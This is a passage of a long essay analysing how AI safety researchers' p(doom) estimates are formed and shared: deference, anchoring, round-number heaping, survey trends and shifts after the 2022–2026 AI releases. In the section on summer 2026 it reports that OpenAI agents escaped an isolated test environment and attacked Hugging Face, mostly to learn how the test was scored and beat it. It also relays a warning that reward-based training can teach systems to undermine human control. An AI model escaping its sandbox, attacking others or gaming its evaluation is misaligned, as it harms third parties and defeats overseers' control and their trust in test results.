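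Clarke thought that people would then become overconfident from hearing the same views repeatedly, and that those who talk mostly to one another would converge for no good reason. People who don't discuss how they defer also never have to check whether they do it sensibly. He suggested that people say whom they are relying on and how. For example, someone could say that they put their own numbers into another person's model after half an hour's thought. He suspected that this would also help discussions of p(doom).

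A reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions may therefore have been little more than one, and hearing them all should not have counted as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, so a borrowed opinion can still be correct.

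People don't always know whom they defer to, so they can't always report it. Another reader of Clarke's post described hearing that AI is some number of years away for various technical reasons. The listener may believe the reasons persuaded them, when they mostly served as an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. A researcher in this position would sincerely report the resulting view as an independent impression.

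A third reader pointed out that people can also react against a view because of who holds it. If a critic whom nobody in the field takes seriously says that current methods can't lead to AGI, some people might become more convinced that AGI is near. This "anti-deference" is also conformity if they react this way because their group dismisses the critic, but it would push their estimates away from the critic's and widen the overall spread.

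In October 2022, Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on timelines. The 91 respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had written a long and widely read report on the subject. Clarke and a colleague also grouped people whose views seemed to depend on similar assumptions, because deferring to two members of such a group is much like deferring to one of them twice.

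This survey is the most direct evidence available of who influences whom, and much more than anyone has offered about deference around MIRI. But anyone could take part, and participants had probably just read a post about the dangers of unacknowledged deference. Forum users are also a broader group than AI safety researchers. And because the survey was about timelines, it may be weak evidence about deference on p(doom). Among the 2026 summit attendees, timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variance in risk estimates, so someone could adopt Cotra's timeline without adopting her view of the risk.

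The answers also depend on how well people can tell where their views come from. One respondent later thought they might have claimed a view of their own when they really had confusion, some strong intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Even when they thought they had an opinion, it was heavily influenced by Cotra having said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo having said five to seven years. If others made the same mistake, the number of people who named themselves is too high.

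### Anchors

A number can pull people's estimates toward it even if they don't trust its source. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

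The effect has replicated well when people have to compare their answer with the anchor. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested four later anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, on thousands of people in 36 samples and found larger effects than in the original study. The evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely notice. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) found no good evidence that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant with a high number in its name.

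So seeing a p(doom) figure briefly on a list may have little effect on a researcher's own estimate. The BBC presenter who asked Hinton whether the risk was above 10% followed the stronger procedure almost exactly. He answered 10%, but he had been giving similar figures for years and might have said the same if she had named no number.

*If Anyone Builds It* quotes an even clearer case from 2023. An interviewer guessed that their own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Jan Leike, who then co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, replied that he would probably give the same range. Compilers now list 10% to 90% as Leike's estimate, although both numbers came from the interviewer. He may well have believed it, since the range is wide enough for most of the field to agree with.

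### Did published figures pull readers low?

Bensinger thought something similar had happened to people who read about AI risk. Commenting on Carlsmith's report in 2021, he complained that effective altruists had a record of understating their probabilities in public. One of his examples was 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate of "between 1% and 10%". Another was Holden Karnofsky, who said in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10%", or at least 1% if he wanted to be very sure.

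Karnofsky's wording makes sense for someone justifying a decision, because a low figure is easier to defend and may be enough to support it. But Bensinger argued that readers never learn the upper end of the writer's range and anchor on its lower end. He thought each writer's caution might be reasonable, but that together they gave the community a skewed picture. He compared this to experts who played down their worries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He also rejected the defence that AI is hard to forecast, since uncertainty should have widened the range instead of keeping it below 10%.

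Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's picture of the field outside MIRI conflicted with what he had heard from the specialists he consulted. The public estimates most salient to him were Toby Ord's 10% by 2100 and medians of 5% in both a 2017 survey of AI researchers and a 2008 FHI survey. He agreed that it would be cautious to draw attention to the higher estimates, and said he might revise the report to do so. But he wanted to keep that separate from stating his best guess, which he was trying not to lowball, as people can do to avoid looking alarmist, or highball to be on the safe side.

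Carlsmith's own six premises multiplied to about 5%, the same as both medians. This could be a coincidence, or he could have stopped looking for faults once he reached a familiar figure, as physicists did when their results came close to the accepted speed of light. Someone who multiplies six uncertain numbers may be more likely to recheck them after getting 40% than after getting 5%. Carlsmith was open about which figures he had in mind, so we can raise the question, but nothing he published can answer it.

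The survey that Bensinger ran soon afterwards supports part of each side's case. If the published figures had strongly anchored safety researchers, their medians would probably have been lower than 20% and 30%. So the low figures don't seem to have influenced specialists much, as they had plenty of other material to think about. But someone who had read only Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours and the older surveys would not have known that the specialists' estimates were so high. One commenter noticed that the published sources clustered around 3% and the safety researchers around 30%, and thought both were skewed in the direction one would expect. Writers and organisations gain credibility from low numbers, while people who choose to work on AI safety are already worried.

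People can also put pressure on others to raise their estimates. In 2023 Kokotajlo put the risk at 70% and said that anyone below about 20% was "being very unreasonable". A reader with no strong opinion might raise their estimate because Kokotajlo knows the subject, because they anchored on 70%, or because they don't want to seem unreasonable. Only the last would be conformity, but all three would produce the same number.

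### Is 5% suspiciously common?

In a forum discussion about social pressure in the field, a commenter suspected that people use 5% to mean "can't rule it out." The commenter was replying to an employee of 80,000 Hours whose own estimate was near 5%. The median in surveys of AI researchers in 2017 and 2023 was also 5%, Carlsmith's report came to about 5%, and four of the seven forecasts in the briefing for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were exactly 5%.

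A median can stay at 5% while opinions change if many people choose that round number, so a stable median is less remarkable than it looks. Suppose 40% of respondents answer below 5%, 15% answer exactly 5% and 45% answer above it. The median is 5%, and it stays there if opinion shifts so that 46% are below and 39% above.

The suspicion also fits AI researchers in general better than safety researchers, whose medians were 20% or more in 2021 and 2026. In safety researchers' answers, 10% stands out. In 2021, ten of the 43 people who gave a single figure for the question about technical research answered exactly 10%.

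Rounding alone could account for that. Suppose beliefs were normally distributed in log odds around the median of 20%, with a standard deviation between 1.3 and 1.7, and everyone whose estimate fell between 7.5% and 15% wrote down 10%. Then seven to nine of the 43 would have answered 10% without copying anyone. Rounding is a weaker explanation for the cluster among FHI staff, half of whom answered 10%, though that cluster is only five people.

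Statisticians call the clustering of answers on round numbers heaping. It happens when people report their weight or how many cigarettes they smoke, and nobody takes it as a sign of copying there. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% may just not want to claim more precision.

Heaping also makes real copying harder to detect, because people can easily arrive at the same round number independently. Five researchers who all said 37% would be much more suspicious than five who all said 10%, just as two students who make the same strange mistake are more suspicious than two who give the same correct answer. Paul Christiano's 46% is the only estimate quoted in If Anyone Builds It that isn't a multiple of five. Some compilers have rounded it to 50%, so even an unusual number can become hard to trace as people repeat it.

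A better test would compare the heaps before and after a well-known person published a number. If Ord's book led researchers to copy his 10%, the share answering exactly 10% should have jumped after March 2020, while the shares answering 5% and 20% fell. Testing this would require surveys that asked the same question in the same format before and after the book came out, and nobody seems to have run them.

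### Do discounts reward higher numbers?

The 80,000 Hours employee explained how they had arrived at 5%. They listened to people who knew a lot about AI and gave high estimates, found the arguments fairly persuasive, and ended up with a middling to high probability. They then lowered it because they worried about the social environment where those people had formed their views, and called this deferring "at a discount". They also recognized that discounting gave people with high estimates a reason to state even higher ones, so that listeners would end up closer to the speakers' real estimates.

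The incentive to exaggerate can be strong. Suppose a listener starts at 5% and moves halfway, in log odds, towards whatever a speaker says. A speaker who honestly reports a belief of 50% will bring the listener to 19%. To bring the listener to 50%, the speaker would have to claim 95%, or about 99.99% if the listener grows suspicious and moves only a quarter of the way. Exaggeration leads listeners to discount more, which leads speakers to exaggerate more, and the stated estimates spread apart even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

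Probably few researchers do this. The commenter who complained about 5% replied that the incentive could exist but that they didn't see it having an effect. The five MIRI respondents of 2021 averaged 70% on the question about technical research in a survey that published no names, so their high estimates are not just a performance for the public, though they knew other people would read the results and so had some reason to exaggerate. Hinton does the opposite, mostly giving the lower of his two figures.

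Discounting may still affect how people read the spread. If people with low estimates discount the high ones and people with high estimates dismiss the low ones, the numbers circulate widely without changing anyone's mind. One critic of p(doom) says people openly advise others to ignore anyone whose number is too far from their own. A field like that could keep a wide range of estimates while each person considered only those closest to their own, as in the bounded-confidence model.

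### Should people exchange the numbers at all?

Some people would prefer that researchers stop exchanging p(doom) estimates. *If Anyone Builds It* complains that people in Silicon Valley swap the numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and adds that a high p(doom) can mean either that nobody can prevent a catastrophe or that people could but won't. If everyone assumes the first meaning, the estimates could influence the outcome as well as one another, by discouraging efforts that would have prevented a catastrophe.

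The critic who asks others to record him as 100% argued more generally in 2026 that people should exchange evidence, not conclusions. To explain why, he invented a pessimist called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, only because of his gloomy temperament. Gloomer then learns of a promising safety technique and counts it as 11 to 1 evidence in humanity's favour. This reduces his odds of extinction to 9 to 1, a p(doom) of 90%.

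A listener's estimate can rise or fall depending on what she asks Gloomer. Suppose she starts at 25%. If she hears only his number and moves halfway towards it in log odds, her estimate rises to 63%. If she instead hears about the technique and agrees that it is 11-to-1 evidence against doom, her estimate falls to about 3%. Gloomer's p(doom) mostly reflects his temperament, and the only thing he has learned, the technique, is a reason for a lower estimate.

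Two people who tell each other their reasons may still disagree about how strong those reasons are. Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast Doom Debates for a p(doom), defends the question on narrower grounds. If everyone were between 10% and 90%, he says, he would agree that arguing over the exact figure was a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or dispute that the question makes sense. He found a debate between Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had answered over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. For this purpose, the number only has to show roughly where someone stands, and nobody needs to average it with other people's numbers.

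Another defender of the question worried that without it, people would misjudge what their colleagues believe. Many researchers who think humanity is probably doomed are cheerful in conversation and rarely bring it up, so a newcomer may take them for optimists. Asking how serious the risk is doesn't help much, because they will say "high", as a climate scientist would about climate change. If researchers stopped giving numbers, newcomers would have to guess their views from tone of voice. They could easily guess wrong, as the most worried participants in FRI's tournament did, and they would have few other ways to discover the mistake.

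## Shifts in the estimates after the AI releases of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within weeks, nearly everyone in AI safety could try the same systems, and some of the best-known people in AI had publicly said they were worried. Researchers who raised their estimates at that time may have been responding to the systems, to those statements, or to both. From outside, a common response to evidence can look much like a cascade, in which people change their estimates because others have. In both cases, estimates change at about the same time and often in the same direction.

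### What evidence and imitation would each do

Suppose three researchers put the risk at 5%, 20% and 80%, and a new AI system gives all of them evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Or suppose they learn nothing from the system, but a prominent person puts the risk at 50% and each of them moves a quarter of the way to that figure in log odds.

| Starting estimate | After evidence that doubles the odds | After moving a quarter of the way to 50% |
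|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 33% | 26% |
| 80% | 89% | 74% |
| Distance from lowest to highest, in log odds: 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The researcher who started at 5% ends up in almost the same place either way, so her new estimate reveals very little about why she moved. The one who started at 80% is more informative, because the evidence raises his estimate and imitation lowers it. The best test of a cascade would therefore be what happened to people who were already more worried than whoever made the headlines. (It wouldn't work if everyone was imitating Yudkowsky, since hardly anyone was above him.)

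The distance in log odds stays the same only if the evidence is equally strong for everyone, and often it isn't. Suppose two researchers agree that AGI would have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people built it this century. One is 90% sure that people will build it and the other only 20% sure, so their overall estimates are 18% and 4%. If both conclude from GPT-4 that AGI is 95% likely, both estimates become 19%. The gap closes without either researcher influencing the other, because they disagreed only about whether people would build AGI. So a shrinking spread after a major release would not prove conformity.

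Economists use "cascade" more strictly. In a model that Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published in 1992, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not why. For example, researchers might start at even odds on whether the risk is higher than people had thought, and each might have one private piece of evidence that either doubles or halves those odds. The first two find evidence that the risk is higher and raise their estimates in public. The third finds evidence that it is lower, but two doublings and one halving still leave the odds at 2 to 1, so she raises her estimate too. Everyone after her is in the same position. Ten researchers could all raise their estimates because of two pieces of evidence, even if none of them reasoned badly.

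The cascade happens because people see only the direction in which others moved. If the third researcher had given an exact number or explained her reasons, the fourth could have taken her doubts into account. A cascade should therefore be harder to start among people who share precise estimates than among people who say only that they have become more worried.

### Who changed their number, and who changed their tone

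Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022. He proposed judging projects by how much they improve humanity's log odds of survival, but he rounded the chance of survival to 0%. He had sounded almost as pessimistic in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, so he was probably stating a view he already held more than changing it.

The next month, Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his estimate had risen from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10%. This is the clearest dated revision by anyone in the field, and it came six months before ChatGPT. He gave no reasons in the note. The timing fits an influence from Yudkowsky's post, from reviews of his report by people who thought his figure was too low, or from new AI systems. That spring, Google had announced the language model PaLM and OpenAI the image generator DALL-E 2, both strikingly better than earlier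 systems. The change also wasn't very large compared with how much his estimate already varied with his mood.

Several researchers made public statements about AI risk in quick succession in spring 2023. Hinton said in March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Bengio signed an open letter that month calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Christiano published detailed estimates in late April, and Hinton left Google a few days later to speak freely about the dangers.

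| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | About 5%, April 2021 | Over 10%, May 2022 | Yes, but both precede ChatGPT |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65%, 2021 | 70%, 2023 | Roughly; the earlier one covers only Carlsmith's scenario up to 2070 |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20%, 2021 | Over 80%, listed 2025 | Perhaps; both come from compilers |
| Paul Christiano | One type of alignment failure only | 46%, April 2023 | No |
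| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Survival rounded to 0%, April 2022 | 99.5%, published 2025 | Hardly any change |
| Yoshua Bengio | None | 20%, July 2023 | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | None | 10% to 20%, December 2024 | No |

Only Kokotajlo and Hendrycks have numbers from both before and after ChatGPT that are at all comparable. Kokotajlo's estimate hardly changed, although the podcast comparison lists him at around 20%, which would be a large fall if it is right. According to Wikipedia's list, Hendrycks was at about 20% in 2021, so the odds he gives have risen at least 16-fold. He was already alarmed enough in 2022 to help found the Center for AI Safety, and the list doesn't show how much of the rise came after that.

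Christiano's post shows how large a change in an estimate has to be before it is meaningful. He put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. The odds at 66% are about four times those at 33%. By that standard, Kokotajlo's and Carlsmith's changes don't stand out from ordinary variation, but the one reported for Hendrycks clearly does.

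Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about when AI smarter than people would arrive. Hinton told The New York Times that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. He soon suggested 5 to 20 years. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Bengio saying that he and others had expected such AI in "decades or centuries", but that it might come in just a few years. Hinton also gave a technical reason for worrying more, which is that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them at once, while people can't. Someone merely following the crowd would have less need of such a reason, though people can also find reasons after changing their minds.

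Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023. It contains no probability, so people with estimates of 2% and 90% could both sign. According to the page introducing it, voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and the statement was meant to help overcome this. That suggests a third explanation for the rush of 2023, besides evidence and imitation. Some people may have held the same estimates for years and felt able to talk about them only once others did.

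Early access to GPT-4 could have served as a natural experiment to separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have collected the necessary estimates. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and let some outsiders test it before the release, including people at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. If the model itself led people to raise their estimates, those with early access should have done so in autumn 2022 and everyone else in March 2023. If the public warnings were the cause, both groups' estimates should have changed in spring 2023.

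### Machine-learning authors in 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has better data on when estimates shifted. It asked the risk questions in nearly identical words each time, which none of the surveys of safety researchers did. But it surveys people who publish at leading machine-learning venues, few of whom are safety researchers. According to its *FAQ* on survey methods, 10.3% have a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

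It ran the most recent survey in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the figures below from that survey come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
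| Median probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

(*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey, which makes no difference here.)

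ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings of spring 2023 all came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those roughly 15 months, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 12 years closer, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Most respondents evidently noticed that AI was improving faster than they had expected. But if fear had spread from Hinton and Bengio through their colleagues, the risk estimate should have risen by October, five months after the statement on extinction. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 was also the same as in 2016.

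The pattern had reversed by December 2024, when the date had moved only another five years but the median risk had doubled. Hinton had won the Nobel Prize two months earlier and used the occasion to warn about AI, so his new prestige might have had some effect. OpenAI had also just introduced models that reason at length before answering, which plausibly provided new evidence. The survey data can't distinguish the effect of Hinton's prestige from the effect of the new models.

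The doubling of the median also exaggerates the underlying change. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question asked in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so if one or two people in every hundred had written 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. Some researchers did become more worried, but because people tend to give round numbers, a small shift was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next.

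The samples also changed. The 2022 survey covered authors at two conferences and the later ones covered authors at six venues, though AI Impacts found that this made little difference to the answers on extinction. The response rate was a third lower in 2024 than in 2023. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024 because those companies publish less than they used to. If these researchers are more impressed by recent progress than academics are, underrepresenting them would have hidden some of the shift in estimates.

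AI Impacts argues that worried people did not inflate the results by replying more often. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. More importantly, respondents who had thought about smarter-than-human machines only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but this is a good argument. It is also useful evidence about conformity, since people who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have adopted a number from the AI safety field. However, their 5% may only mean that they can't rule out existential catastrophe.

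The same breakdown for 2024 would help explain the rise. If estimates also rose from 5% to 10% among people who rarely think about the subject, those people were probably reacting to widely used AI systems. If estimates rose only among people who follow the debate, they could have been reacting to its arguments or to one another.

By December 2024, machine-learning authors had moved closer to the safety researchers. The odds at the 2026 summit's median of 25% are three times the odds at 10% and six times the odds at 5%. The safety researchers' own estimates show no clear rise, since their 2026 median lies between the two medians from 2021. Different people answered different questions, so this can't rule out a modest change in either direction, but it is evidence against a large, field-wide rise in alarm after ChatGPT that lasted until 2026.

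### Why the dates moved more than the risk

One might expect anyone who brings their date for advanced AI forward by 12 years to become more worried too. But the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe is different from the probability that it does so soon:

risk within a period = chance of powerful AI in that period × chance of catastrophe given powerful AI

Suppose a researcher thinks powerful AI would have a 22% chance of leading to a takeover soon after people build it. If she raises the chance that such AI arrives within five years from 10% to 50%, her estimate of a takeover in that period rises from 2.2% to 11%. But if she was always nearly sure that it would arrive eventually, her p(doom) stays at about 22%, even though she would have good reason to sound far more alarmed.

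The risk should rise somewhat if faster progress leaves people less time to prepare. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts on its panel, who are not mainly safety researchers, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

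Those medians give a rough idea of how much a change in timelines should matter. If someone accepted both figures, treated the two scenarios as the only possibilities, and raised their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their overall estimate would rise from 3.6% to 6%. That increase would be easy to miss in a survey where many people answer in multiples of five.

### When the same news lowers an estimate

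An AI release can give people reasons both to raise and to lower their estimates. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters, some of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4. Their group's median fell from 25% to 20%, a change that requires only enough evidence to lower the odds by a quarter. A person who thought that GPT-4 itself raised the odds by a third and that the public reaction then lowered them by a quarter would have kept the same estimate.

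So an unchanged estimate doesn't necessarily mean someone ignored the evidence. These participants also lowered their estimates in a month when nearly all the prominent people were expressing more alarm. If they had been imitating those people, they would have raised their estimates or left them unchanged. The sceptics they were debating may have influenced them, but the reason they gave was about the world outside the project.

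In the May 2023 follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of the forecasters kept their 2022 estimates. This is the closest thing to a comparison of the same people before and after the releases. It suggests that for most of them, the new systems, the warnings and the reassuring political reaction either had little effect or roughly cancelled out.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

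Early in 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (Amodei, 2026). He added that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate certainty "or even likelihood", so he was describing how close the danger is and not giving a new p(doom).

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mostly to learn how the test was scored and how to beat it. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

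The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He didn't say whether his estimate had risen since June. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

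These numbers can't show that the summer changed anyone's mind, because none comes with an earlier figure from the same person. "More than 10%" and "at least 10%" are also lower bounds, so someone could truthfully give the same answer before and after a large change in their estimate. Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that the organisation approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that it had released 12 of its 22 interviews.

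Only Hinton's successive estimates can be roughly compared. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 he agreed that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. At a constant rate, that would be about 27% over 30 years, somewhat higher than his earlier estimate. But the 10% figure came from Hubinger, so Hinton's agreement is weak evidence that his own view had changed.

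Christiano changed his tone without giving a numerical estimate. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, he said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, contrasts this with his long-standing expectation of gradual progress. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* lists his reasons. He thought AI systems were getting better at AI research and might fully automate it in several months to several years. He also thought training methods that reward success could teach systems to undermine human control, and that recent incidents had publicly shown such dangers were no longer just theoretical.

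His statement came out a day after Coxon's, but he was explaining a new job, and his reasons concern the technology, mostly its timing. His 46% from 2023 covered the ten years after people build powerful AI, so he could still hold the same estimate and be more frightened now because those ten years might be about to start.

MIRI's estimates show no sign of falling either. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments take aggressive action soon. The five MIRI respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey already averaged 80% on one of its two questions. This doesn't establish a rise, because the newer figure comes from MIRI's research leadership and assumes that governments do not step in. But simple conformity would predict a fall towards the rest of the field for a group so far above the average.

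Coxon called the summer's attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" that could make agreements between American AI companies more realistic, and said such incidents had left him more hopeful about coordination, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*. He still didn't think the field was on course to prevent a global race. Before the attack, some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had similarly expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

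The people who made statements in September seem to have prompted one another to voice views they already held, more than to change their minds. Hubinger wrote his post to support Coxon, and began by saying that Coxon was right about what people at the companies believe. Coxon said that executives choose phrases that sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how suddenly a group can start to act. Suppose one researcher will speak out whatever others do, a second will do so once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten will speak in quick succession. If the second researcher had waited for two people, only the first would have spoken, even though everyone's private estimate would be the same. A journalist would report widespread alarm in the first case and a lone dissenter in the second. This kind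 of conformity affects which estimates the public hears, and it can hide a high estimate for years.

Polls from the autumn don't help much to show whether estimates moved. Between 1 and 9 October, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% had preferred a slower pace. The difference could easily come from the wording or from chance, given the small Cybernews sample. Several news reports presented the newly published AI Impacts results beside the September warnings,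 but the responses were collected too early to reflect any reaction to 2026.

No published panel appears to have followed the same AI safety researchers over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished its round on catastrophic risk in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the Institute asked the same questions again, the June answers would be a useful baseline for measuring shifts among AI experts in general.

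The organisers of the 2026 summit could similarly re-survey the 59 safety leaders who answered in February, before the summer's events. Nine of them gave 70% or more. If the summer's events were evidence of greater danger, those nine should have raised their estimates along with everyone else, but if people have been conforming to the group, the nine should have lowered theirs towards 25%. The organisers would have to allow for people's tendency to follow an extreme answer with a less extreme one, as Christiano's 33%, 50% and 66% illustrate. Asking the same people twice within a few quiet weeks would show how much answers vary when nothing has happened.

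## What people at both ends of the range take for granted

Two researchers can give very different estimates of the risk from AI while agreeing on why the question matters, roughly when the danger will arrive and what form it will take. This worry motivates *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety*.

Someone at 5% and someone at 95% might both accept that:

- a single probability captures what people need to know about the risk;
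- human-level AI is near;
- the main danger is AI that pursues goals of its own;
- existential catastrophe is the right category of harm to estimate.

The first person might add that companies will find and fix dangerous behaviour in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. The second might add that weaker systems won't show the behaviour that matters. That one disagreement would make their odds differ by a factor of 361. In September 2026, International Business Times similarly described five prominent figures as disagreeing on the odds but agreeing that the race to build AI is outpacing the plans to control it.

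### One number for the whole question

In the comments that the organisers of the 2026 survey published, respondents argued about what "disempowerment" means, but none objected to answering with a percentage. The best-known objection comes from the top of the range. In the 2025 thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky gives five reasons for disliking the number:

1. People need to know the risk given some course of action, not the risk overall.
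2. People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of what will happen.
3. The numbers are rough, and forcing an intuition into log odds may distort it.
4. Most people have never had the training in forecasting that would make their number meaningful.
5. People use the number like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without pressure.

Two researchers can hold identical views about AI and still give very different estimates of the risk because they disagree about politics. Suppose both think the risk is 80% if companies build superintelligence soon with today's methods, and 5% if governments stop them. If one gives governments a 10% chance of stopping them and the other gives 90%, their overall estimates are 72.5% and 12.5%. Those estimates are further apart in log odds than the quartiles of the 2026 survey.

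Others in the field have also objected to being asked for a number. Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his estimate because he wasn't confident in it and thought that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers made those numbers seem more important than they are. By September 2026 he was willing to say 10% or more. Many people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that a precise percentage would not help anyone solve the problem.

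The person who reposted the thread liked Yudkowsky's alternative question, about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, but called it a much more opinionated framing. It directs attention to extinction and policy, so it relies on most of the fourth assumption on the list but not on the first. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and how low the risk had to fall before a policy counted as preventing extinction. One of them defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, but thought the most useful probabilities were those that depend on what people do, which is close to Yudkowsky's first point.

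The assumption looks stranger from outside the field. In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that most machine-learning researchers have no stable belief about extinction that a probability could describe. The commenter said they will give a number in a survey, but have mostly set the possibility aside for lack of direct evidence. If so, estimating the probability of doom is partly a habit of the safety field, though some of its most prominent members criticise it.

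### Dates that nearly agree

The second assumption has much broader support. The organisers of the 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. They asked respondents for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a year later than 2045.

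Those five years can't be compared directly with the 36 percentage points between the risk quartiles to show that the respondents agreed more about dates, because years and percentages have no common unit. Converting the dates into probabilities doesn't settle which question divided them more, since the answer depends on the year chosen. Suppose one person's date is 2031 and another's is 2036, and each thinks AGI's chance of arriving stays the same every year until it does. The first would give it a 62% chance of arriving by 2033 and the second 38%, a difference of 1.0 in log odds, or about half the 1.8 between the risk quartiles. Both would give it more than a 99% chance of arriving by 2100, but their log odds would differ by 5.1, nearly three times the difference between the risk quartiles.

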